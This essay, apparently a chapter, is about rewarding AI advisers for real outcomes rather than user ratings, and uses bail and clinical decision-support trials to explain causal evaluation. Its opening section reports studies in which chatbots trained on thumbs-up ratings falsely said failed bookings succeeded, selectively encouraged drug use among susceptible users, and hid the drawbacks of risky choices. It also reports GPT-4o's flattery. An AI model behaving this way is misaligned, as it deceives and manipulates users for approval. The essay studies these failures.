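Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, who asked for emotional support, help with bookings, political opinions or advice on a risky decision. The chatbot learned to say that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when they were told about it.

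In the emotional-support conversations, only some users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged only them. It behaved well with everyone else, so an average over all users would have hidden the harm. The trained models often did no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

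The advice conversations are the most relevant here because the simulated users acted before giving some of their ratings. They were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a pleasant first experience, which could improve their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and none of their experiments involved real users. Still, the example shows why waiting for a result isn't enough if the good effects come before the bad ones.

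Fixing the problem was harder than expected. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of booking at all.

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. OpenAI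 had therefore relied too heavily on user approval twice, in training and in the decision to release. In an earlier statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when user tests looked good, and that it would add tests for flattery to its release checks. More recently, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers used a model to flag interactions that could give users false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than average.

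Ratings were much lower than average when there were signs that users had sent a message Claude wrote for them, to a partner or relative for example, and regretted it. But when users had come to believe something false, ratings were still above average, presumably because most of these users hadn't realised it. The comparison is limited because only some users rate anything, and the signs of harm often included the user's own expression of regret.

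Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out the troubling behaviour, sampled 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices didn't make the behaviour much more or less common. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but such a model wouldn't correct the problem by itself. Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training that accounts for users' long-term outcomes.

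### Asking again later

People can correct a forecast in a later rating if they have since found out that it was wrong. The shoppers discovered that their television lacked 8K, and some of Claude's users saw how their messages were received. A person who still believes a false claim has no reason to correct it. Waiting longer gives people more time to learn the truth, but they also forget what the adviser said, or whether they had already made up their minds before asking. Once they know the result, they may also overestimate how easy it was to foresee and blame the adviser for bad luck.

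However long the trainer waits, the person advised can't see what would have happened otherwise. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020) used data from an existing randomised experiment to estimate how much a US job-training programme had helped different kinds of participants. These estimates were unrelated to what participants said in a survey after the programme about whether it had helped them.

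The answers did correlate with how well people were doing in the job market and how much their situation had improved since before the programme. Neither measure shows what the training did, because people often sign up for training when they are out of work, and many would have found a job without it.

In a later book, *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) compared three such programmes. They found essentially no relationship between participants' answers and estimated effects in two, and a modest one in the third. They suspect the third survey did better because of its question's wording, so better questions may help somewhat.

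A trainer will probably learn more by asking people what they did and how they are now than by asking whether the advice helped. Their answers may still be inaccurate, as they may have been in the UK trial. But the trainer can compare them with answers from people who got different advice or none, which the person advised cannot do.

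## How can we know what would have happened without the advice?

Nobody can observe the same person's results both with and without the advice, but a trainer can estimate the average of each by deciding at random who gets the advice. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each person with a lasting cough sees the chatbot's recommendation to visit a doctor. The toss has nothing to do with their health, income or intentions, so the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. The average result in the advised group then estimates E[Y(advice)] for everyone in the experiment, and the average in the other group estimates E[Y(no advice)]. The difference between them estimates the average value of the advice.

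In the invented doctor example, 7.6% of people had a bad outcome without the advice and 5.8% with it, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone who was meant to get the advice with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they followed it. The advised group's average therefore includes the 300 in every 1,000 who stayed at home. Advice can't help people who ignore it, but leaving them out would mean the two groups were no longer alike.

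### Why not compare followers with non-followers?

Take the version of the example in which seeing a doctor has no effect. Of every 1,000 people, 440 are healthy, with a 2% risk of the bad outcome, and 560 are frail, with a 12% risk. Without advice, 320 healthy people and 80 frail ones see a doctor. Suppose the advice persuades another 100 healthy people and 200 frail ones to go. The advised group then looks like this:

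| | Healthy | Frail | Bad outcomes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a doctor (700) | 420 | 280 | 42 | 6.0% |
| Stayed at home (300) | 20 | 280 | 34 | 11.3% |
| Whole group (1,000) | 440 | 560 | 76 | 7.6% |

The people who went to the doctor had a rate of bad outcomes 5.3 percentage points lower than those who stayed at home, although the visits had no effect. The group without advice also had 76 bad outcomes, so comparing the two whole groups correctly shows no effect. Comparing only the 700 who went with the whole unadvised group would wrongly show a benefit of 1.6 points, because the unadvised group still includes all the frail people who never see a doctor.

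### From the effect of the advice to the effect of the visit

The adviser deserves credit for the 1.8 points. A trainer may also want to know how much the visit helped the people whom the advice persuaded, for instance to judge whether more persuasive advice would do more good. The trainer can estimate this from the same experiment, even though it didn't assign visits at random.

In the original example, where visits do help, 300 of every 1,000 people go only if they get the advice. Statisticians call them compliers. If the advice makes no difference to people whose behaviour it doesn't change, the whole effect must come from the compliers. They are 30% of the group, so the visit's effect on them is:

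(7.6 − 5.8) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 1.8 / 0.30 = 6 points

In the version where visits do nothing, the same formula gives 0 / 0.30, which is again correct.

The 6-point estimate is much less precise than the intention-to-treat effect. With 3,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.8 points runs from about 0.5 to 3.1, and dividing by 0.30 widens it to 1.8 to 10.2. The estimate also applies only to the compliers. People who would have gone anyway may have had worse symptoms and gained more from the visit. The trainer can't identify the compliers either, because an advised person who sees a doctor could be one of the 400 who would have gone anyway.

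The formula assumes that the advice affects health only by getting people to the doctor. But being told to see a doctor can itself worry people, or reassure them that there is a sensible next step. Suppose worry raised everyone's risk of the bad outcome by 0.6 points, or reassurance lowered it by as much:

| Side effect of the advice | Bad outcomes with advice | Effect of the advice | Formula's answer for the visit |
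|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 1.8 points | 6 points |
| Worry | 6.4% | 1.2 points | 4 points |
| Reassurance | 5.2% | 2.4 points | 8 points |

The visit is worth 6 points in every row, so the formula is wrong in the last two. The estimated effect of the advice is right in all three, because worry and reassurance are results of the advice and belong in its value. The formula's error grows when the advice changes fewer people's behavior. If uptake had risen by 3 points instead of 30, a side effect of 0.6 points would have shifted the formula's answer by 20 points. Chatbots are especially likely to violate the assumption that advice affects health only through the visit, since a conversation that recommends a doctor may also persuade someone to stop smoking.

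The formula also assumes that the advice leads nobody to do the opposite of what it recommends. Suppose 350 people go because of the advice, while 50 who would have gone stay at home because the chatbot irritated them. Uptake rises by 30 points. If a visit is worth 4 points to the 350 and 10 points to the 50, the advice prevents 14 bad outcomes and causes 5, a net gain of 0.9 points. The formula divides this gain by the rise in uptake and values a visit at 3 points, which is less than it is worth to anyone in either group.

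### A bail experiment in Dane County

Side effects are easier to rule out when the person who gets the advice isn't the one whose outcome matters. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether the arrested person can go free until trial by signing a promise to return, called a signature bond, or must first deposit cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county and researchers at Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran an experiment to test whether a risk-assessment tool would improve these decisions (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

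The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a person's age and criminal history but not their race or gender. It scores, from 1 to 6, their risk of missing a court date and their risk of committing a new crime, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A formula called the Decision Making Framework (DMF) combines these results with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

Court staff calculated the scores for every case, but the judge got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on only if the case number was even. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and prosecutors couldn't influence the numbers. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

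Imai and colleagues assume that the printout could affect an arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, since the person may not know whether the judge had one. This assumption is much more plausible here than for a worried patient. It could still be wrong, because the printout may also have influenced conditions of release such as monitoring, which the analysis leaves out.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the experiment. The printout made the judge 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with the tool, with a standard error of 2.0. According to an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases without the printout and 716 of 948 with it. The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each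 group, so the printout mainly changed who had to pay bail rather than how many people did. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, also found that the type and amount of bail varied less from case to case when the judge had the printout.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

More agreement is an improvement only if the decisions get better. A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Court records show the first kind of error but not the second, because nobody knows how a person who had to pay bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

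Ben-Michael and colleagues show that an experiment can get around it. Let Y(0) be 1 if a person would commit a new crime on a signature bond, and 0 if they wouldn't. In each group, the people with Y(0) = 0 either got a signature bond, which was the right decision, or had to pay bail unnecessarily:

P(Y(0) = 0) = P(Y(0) = 0 and signature bond) + P(Y(0) = 0 and cash bail)

The probability on the left is unknown, but it is the same in both groups, because the case numbers were as good as random. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's therefore cancels it:

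change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct signature bonds)

If the printout leads the judge to give correct signature bonds to an extra 2% of people, it must also have spared 2% of people unnecessary bail. Researchers can therefore measure the change in the error rate without knowing the rate in either group.

The counts that Imai and colleagues published, which use an earlier version of the outcome records, show how this works. The last two rows try out two guesses for the unknown share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond:

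| | No printout (943) | Printout (948) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 |
| Unnecessary bail if the share is 70% | 17.6% | 16.9% | −0.7 |
| Unnecessary bail if the share is 75% | 22.6% | 21.9% | −0.7 |

The guess changes both rates of unnecessary bail but not the difference between them. Before rounding, the two kinds of error together fell by 1.7 points. Chance could easily produce a change of that size, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in either kind of error or in the total when they used the updated records and adjusted for case characteristics. An experiment this size could have missed an improvement of a few points, but its results give no reason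 to reward the tool for the extra agreement.

### What if the tool had decided alone?

Perhaps the printout failed to help because the judge ignored it too often. The experiment had no group in which the tool made the decisions, but the researchers know what it recommended in every case, so they can set limits on how well it could have done.

When the tool and the judge agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements affect the gap between their error rates. In the group without the printout, the judge gave 195 people (20.7%) a signature bond although the tool recommended bail, and how those people behaved shows who was right. The judge set bail for another 89 people (9.4%) although the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what they would have done on one. Each of these 89 cases is an error for the tool if the person would have committed a crime and an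 error for the judge otherwise, so the gap can lie anywhere in a range twice 9.4 points wide, or about 19 points.

Data from the group with the printout narrow this range. In that group, the judge gave signature bonds to more of the people the tool recommended them for, so we know more of their outcomes. Because the groups are alike, that information applies to both, and the range shrinks to 14 points or less.

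The tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did, even under the assumptions most favourable to it. The two generally did not differ significantly in how often a signature bond would have led to a new crime. Which system is better therefore depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge is better if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime after a signature bond. At lower ratios the bounds don't settle the question, and they don't favour the tool at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. Getting the judge to follow the tool more often would probably not have helped, but a reward for agreement would have encouraged exactly that.

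The same method can assess an adviser that no judge ever used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta that is far behind today's best, and found that it too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. The model didn't see the police officer's account or hear the lawyers. They also tested Llama 3 as a replacement for the judge, so the result doesn't show what a judge would have done with its advice.

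### The full results

These analyses cover only part of the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results for all 30 months, with two years of follow-up. The judges' decisions again moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout and 58% when the judge did not. But a new crime was committed by 28% of people in the printout group and 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The printout also had no detectable effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

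Danser and colleagues' best guesses at an explanation are that the scores were poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones and that bail itself had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss a court date on a signature bond but not on bail. If so, even perfect advice about bail could have changed the outcome for only about one person in twenty. A trainer who saw only the null result couldn't tell whether to improve the adviser or to have it advise on a different decision.

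According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county planned to print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. That was four years before the summary of these results appeared, and it left no group without the printout for later comparisons.

### When the same person gets advice again and again

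Judges in Dane County decided some cases with the tool's printout and others without it. After seeing hundreds of printouts, they may have started to assess cases the way the tool does even when they had no printout, or become less careful in those cases. Imai and colleagues looked for effects of earlier cases on later ones and found none, but they acknowledge that their test may have been too weak to detect them.

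Such effects can make useless advice look valuable. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time both before ever using an AI adviser and while using it. After a year of relying on it, the doctor is right only 62% of the time without it. An experiment that then switches the adviser on and off at random from one patient to the next will show a benefit of 8 percentage points, all of it due to the doctor's lost skill.

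Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They propose measuring four effects:

- **Global:** always having the advice, compared with never having it.
- **Immediate:** getting the advice for the first time, compared with never having it.
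- **Habituation:** having had the advice all along, compared with getting it for the first time.
- **Skilling:** losing the advice after steady use, compared with never having had it.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If advice improves a doctor's first decision by 5 points, but growing reliance on it later worsens decisions by 8, the global effect is −3. A short trial would mostly measure the 5-point gain. In the earlier doctor example, the global effect is zero and the skilling effect is −8.

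Wang and Baiocchi separate these effects by randomising the people who make decisions instead of the individual decisions. Some always get the advice, some never do, and the rest start or stop at randomly chosen times. This removes the bias, but the estimates are less precise, and the experiment needs many decision-makers. The method also assumes that the adviser stays the same throughout. A chatbot in training keeps changing, so the results may describe an outdated version by the time the trial ends.

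### Which conversation earned the credit?

Even with a perfect trial of the doctor advice, a trainer wouldn't know which conversations to reward. The trial would show 18 fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 people advised, but not which people avoided them. The figures would be the same whether the advice helped 18 people and harmed nobody, or helped 28 and harmed 10, for instance through unnecessary treatment. Telling these cases apart would require knowing each person's outcome both with and without the advice.

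A training algorithm can learn without knowing what would have happened without the advice, as long as it varies the advice at random and has enough outcomes for better advice to receive slightly more reward on average. A trainer could instead give one version of the chatbot to half the users and another to the rest, then reward the version with the better average outcome. That comparison is fair, but it produces a single number for thousands of conversations and doesn't show which reply or sentence made the difference.

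This also assumes that one person's advice doesn't affect anyone else. Suppose advised people pass the recommendation on to friends in the unadvised group, and 50% of that group now see a doctor instead of 40%. That group's rate of bad outcomes falls from 7.6% to 7%, so the measured effect of the advice shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.2, even though the advice helped more people.

The comparison can also overstate the value of the advice. If the extra patients fill the available appointments and only 35% of the unadvised group manage to see a doctor, that group's rate rises to 7.9% and the advice appears to be worth 2.1 points. Some of that benefit comes from the comparison group losing appointments, and it would disappear if everyone got the advice.

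The usual remedy is to randomise whole towns or clinics, so that most of the people who influence one another are in the same group. This makes the experiment much less informative for its size. With 20 towns of 300 people each, a trainer has 6,000 people but only 20 units to assign at random, and ordinary differences between towns could easily hide an effect of 1.8 points.

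## Does decision support that improves decisions also improve patients' health?

The Dane County experiment couldn't show what better decisions are worth, because the printout didn't measurably improve the judge's decisions. Medicine allows a fuller test. Many clinicians use decision support, software that comments on their work while they treat a patient, and researchers can measure its effect on both their decisions and their patients' health. Decision quality would be a far more convenient reward than health, because doctors can judge a decision from the notes within days and every visit yields a score. But it is a good reward only if better decisions make patients healthier.

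Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has a decision-support tool called AI Consult that researchers have studied three times. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of Penda's patients. AI Consult sends their notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment, which the officer can ignore.

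### Better decisions at Penda Health

In the first version, officers had to click a button to get advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of doctors review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which an officer had requested advice. The doctors judged that 99% of the advice fitted local guidelines, but in 62% of visits the officer changed nothing in response. In 115 visits (7.8%) the advice included something potentially harmful, such as an unsuitable medicine, and in 67 of these at least part of it appeared in the final notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

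Officers therefore took up 58% of the harmful advice. Their original notes had raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and the tool led them to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Some of this difference may come from how the reviewers counted. A check of the 37 most serious cases found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistake already in the notes. An officer can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan.

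In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs in the background, checks the notes whenever the officer finishes a section, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they can leave their plan unchanged. Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits. Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

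Most of this improvement came only after Penda worked to get officers to act on the alerts. In the first month, red alerts were unresolved at the end of 35–40% of visits, whether or not the officer could see them, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then had colleagues coach the officers and showed each officer how they ranked against the others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The officers also seem to have learned from the tool, since their first drafts triggered fewer red alerts over time.

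The raters saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones. If an officer explained a treatment to the patient without writing it down, a rater could count the explanation as missing. Some of the gain may therefore come from better record-keeping. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, which makes the measure noisy but doesn't favour either group. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-authored it.

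Korom and colleagues had little information about the patients' health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. Chance could easily explain the difference, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' behaviour was also a misleading guide to the quality of their care. Among patients who got medicines the raters judged unsuitable, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only suitable ones. Perhaps fewer of them went elsewhere because they had got the medicine they wanted.

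### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the new version. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and interviewers phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned trip to a hospital, a missed diagnosis and death.

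The tool again improved the notes. The odds that an officer recorded an appropriate treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with it. Yet treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the tool group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the result pointed the other way. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, meaning that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

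| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because half of the patients in that group attend clinic A, where failure is more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

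The Kenyan trial had this kind of imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the tool group and 8.6% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic accounted for 1.9% and 13%. The trial randomised officers instead of patients, and with only 103 officers, chance can leave large differences between the groups. If failure was more common at the clinics where the tool group had a larger share of its patients, that would explain the reversal. In a clinic-by-clinic analysis, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each estimate was very imprecise.

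The adjusted figure is the better guide because it accounts for differences between the groups being compared, but it depends on a statistical model. A trainer who rewarded each good outcome without adjustment would have given the tool slightly less reward than no tool.

The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, so the tool may have made no difference, but it also includes a reduction of a quarter, which is close to the best estimate. The trial was designed to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, an odds ratio of about 0.5. A benefit that large is unlikely because it lies just outside the interval, although a second analysis had a slightly wider interval that reached 0.50. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 prevented to 1 caused. Preventing even 5 could be well worth it, since GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per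 patient, which would come to $8 per failure prevented, before the cost of software and staff.

GPT-4o is far behind the models available in late 2026, but a better model might not have changed the result much. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%.

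### How many patients would it take?

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the rate of the bad outcome without the tool, and p₂ is the rate with it. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the bracketed term is 0.0196 + 0.0148 and the squared difference is 0.000025, which gives about 10,800 patients per group.

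| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | 54,800 |

In every row but the second, the tool prevents a quarter of the bad outcomes. Detecting that reduction takes more patients when the outcome is rarer.

These figures assume that each patient's result is independent of the others, but patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results. The Kenyan trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients needed by 1.5. With that adjustment, a trial to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would need about 16,200 patients per group, more than three times as many as this one had. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it were admitted to hospital or died, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on that outcome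 would take more than 100,000 patients.

Together, the two Penda studies suggest the true effect may be even smaller. In the 2025 study, about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error. In the trial, only 2% of treatments failed. Even if every failure followed an error, only about 3.5% of visits with errors would end in failure. The tool removed treatment errors from about 7 in every 100 visits. At that rate, it would prevent about 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients, unless the errors it removed were more dangerous than most. A trial would need about 46,000 patients per group to detect that effect, before allowing for clustering.

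So the raters may have been right about the errors, even though most of the errors had no consequences that showed up within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. Clinicians may reason better about these patients and still change their health very little.

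Because outcomes are expensive to measure, many trials measure only the decision. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, had cardiologists assess 107 cases with and without help from AMIE, an experimental Google system. Specialists found significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. The cases came from old records, so the advice couldn't affect anyone's health. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, counted 88 published randomised trials of medical AI in April 2024 and found none whose main goal was to reduce deaths.

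### What older alerts achieved

Decision support is much older than chatbots, and its earlier forms also improved care more than they improved health. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 controlled trials of on-screen prompts, such as reminders to vaccinate or warnings about a prescription. The prompts raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from a typical 39% to about 45%. In the 30 trials that also reported clinical results, such as controlled blood pressure, the share of patients with a good result rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points.

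A 5.8-point change in care can't be expected to change health by 5.8 points, because many patients do well without the recommended care and some do badly with it. The 30 trials were also only a subset, with different conditions and goals. But *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, an earlier review of prompts for chronic diseases that covered trials up to January 2010, found the same pattern. Care improved in 52% of the trials that measured it, and patients' results improved in 31% of the trials that measured those.

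Low uptake is part of the reason. According to Healthcare Economist, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) found in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* that clinicians used these systems 34.2% of the time, and that only about one study in eight reported uptake. Kwan and colleagues found larger improvements in care where clinicians had to give a reason for declining the advice, and where they could carry it out from the same screen.

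Getting clinicians to follow advice more often doesn't help patients if the recommended action does no good. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up that alerted clinicians when a hospital patient's kidneys were suddenly failing. They randomised 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. Clinicians who saw the alert gave slightly more intravenous fluids and ordered slightly more tests. But 21.3% of patients in the alert group died, needed dialysis or got worse within two weeks, compared with 20.9% of those in the group without alerts. These outcomes were common enough that the trial had 90% power to detect a one-fifth reduction in them.

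At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without it. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, so the difference could be due to chance. The alert could also have caused real harm, since doctors have no proven treatment for acute kidney injury and an alert may lead them to do something unnecessary. A later meta-analysis, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, found that such alerts had no clear effect on deaths, but that patients with alerts received more dialysis.

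According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, 7 of 10 non-randomised studies of these alerts had reported better results for patients, while three randomised trials, which provide stronger evidence, suggested less benefit and possible harm.

### When fewer patients died

Two large trials did find fewer deaths. One tested an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. The software alerted a patient's nurse and doctor when it detected two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a change in mental state. NEJM Clinician reports that the hospitals trained staff to respond and expected them to acknowledge each alert.

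According to Critical Care Reviews, Arabi and colleagues (2025) analysed 60,055 admissions. In the raw figures, 3.2% of patients died with the alert and 3.1% without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (interval 7% to 23% lower). As in Kenya, the adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, but here the main reason was probably when patients were admitted. The wards switched from silent to visible alerts one group after another, in random order, so most patients with visible alerts came later. The trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group arrived with COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others.

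*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* set out the method of adjustment in advance, so the researchers didn't choose it to get a favourable answer. The result still depends on how well the model separates the effect of the alert from that of the pandemic. Some outcomes were also worse with the alert. More patients started dialysis, and more had emergencies that called out the resuscitation team, even after adjustment.

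The other trial needs less adjustment because it randomised individual patients. Lin and colleagues' *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested an AI system that reads electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and identifies patients at high risk of dying. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 doctors in Taiwan. Doctors got a text message within minutes if the system flagged a patient in the alert group as high risk, according to the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023). Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group.

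The reduction was mainly among high-risk patients, whose death rate was 31% lower with the alert. HCPLive (2024) reports that these patients also got more intensive care, which makes the result easier to believe. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, covered no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its main result.

Both successful alerts told a clinician that a particular patient might be in immediate danger, and the hospital could respond, for example by giving antibiotics for sepsis or moving the patient to intensive care. AI Consult comments on every visit, and most of those patients will recover anyway. The kidney alert identified patients in danger, but there was no proven treatment to give them. This explanation fits the four trials, but they differ in many other ways, and it is easy to find a pattern among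 four results after the fact. Kwan and colleagues compared 122 trials and still couldn't explain most of the variation in how much care improved.

The same change in care can also have different value for different patients. Intravenous fluids became more common in both the kidney trial and the sepsis trial. In the kidney trial, 38.4% of patients with the alert had fluids ordered within a day, compared with 34.8% of those without it. In the sepsis trial, among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% got fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert and 6.8% when they couldn't. A trainer who rewarded alerts for getting patients more fluids would have rewarded both, though only the sepsis trial found fewer deaths.

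## What can be done when results arrive months or years late?

Interviewers in the Kenyan trial made their last calls to patients two weeks after the visit, which is far too early to judge advice about changing careers or saving for retirement. Waiting longer creates three problems.

Waiting for results leaves time for fewer rounds of training. Ma and colleagues could update their largest proof-writing model about once an hour. A trainer who waits six months for the results of each batch of advice, and trains on them before giving the next batch, gets two rounds a year. Collecting more conversations in each batch makes the results more reliable but doesn't add rounds.

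Over a longer wait, unrelated events also have more time to affect people's outcomes. Detecting the drop from 7.6% to 5.8% in the invented doctor example took about 3,000 people in each group. Suppose a longer follow-up includes unrelated illnesses that raise both rates by 10 points. The advice still prevents 18 bad outcomes per 1,000 people, but detecting this now takes about 6,700 people per group.

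Finally, the model may be obsolete before the results of its advice are known. Some findings remain useful, such as evidence that people with a five-week cough benefit from seeing a doctor, but evidence about how well one model persuades people to go may not apply to its successor.

### Spreading a late reward over earlier steps

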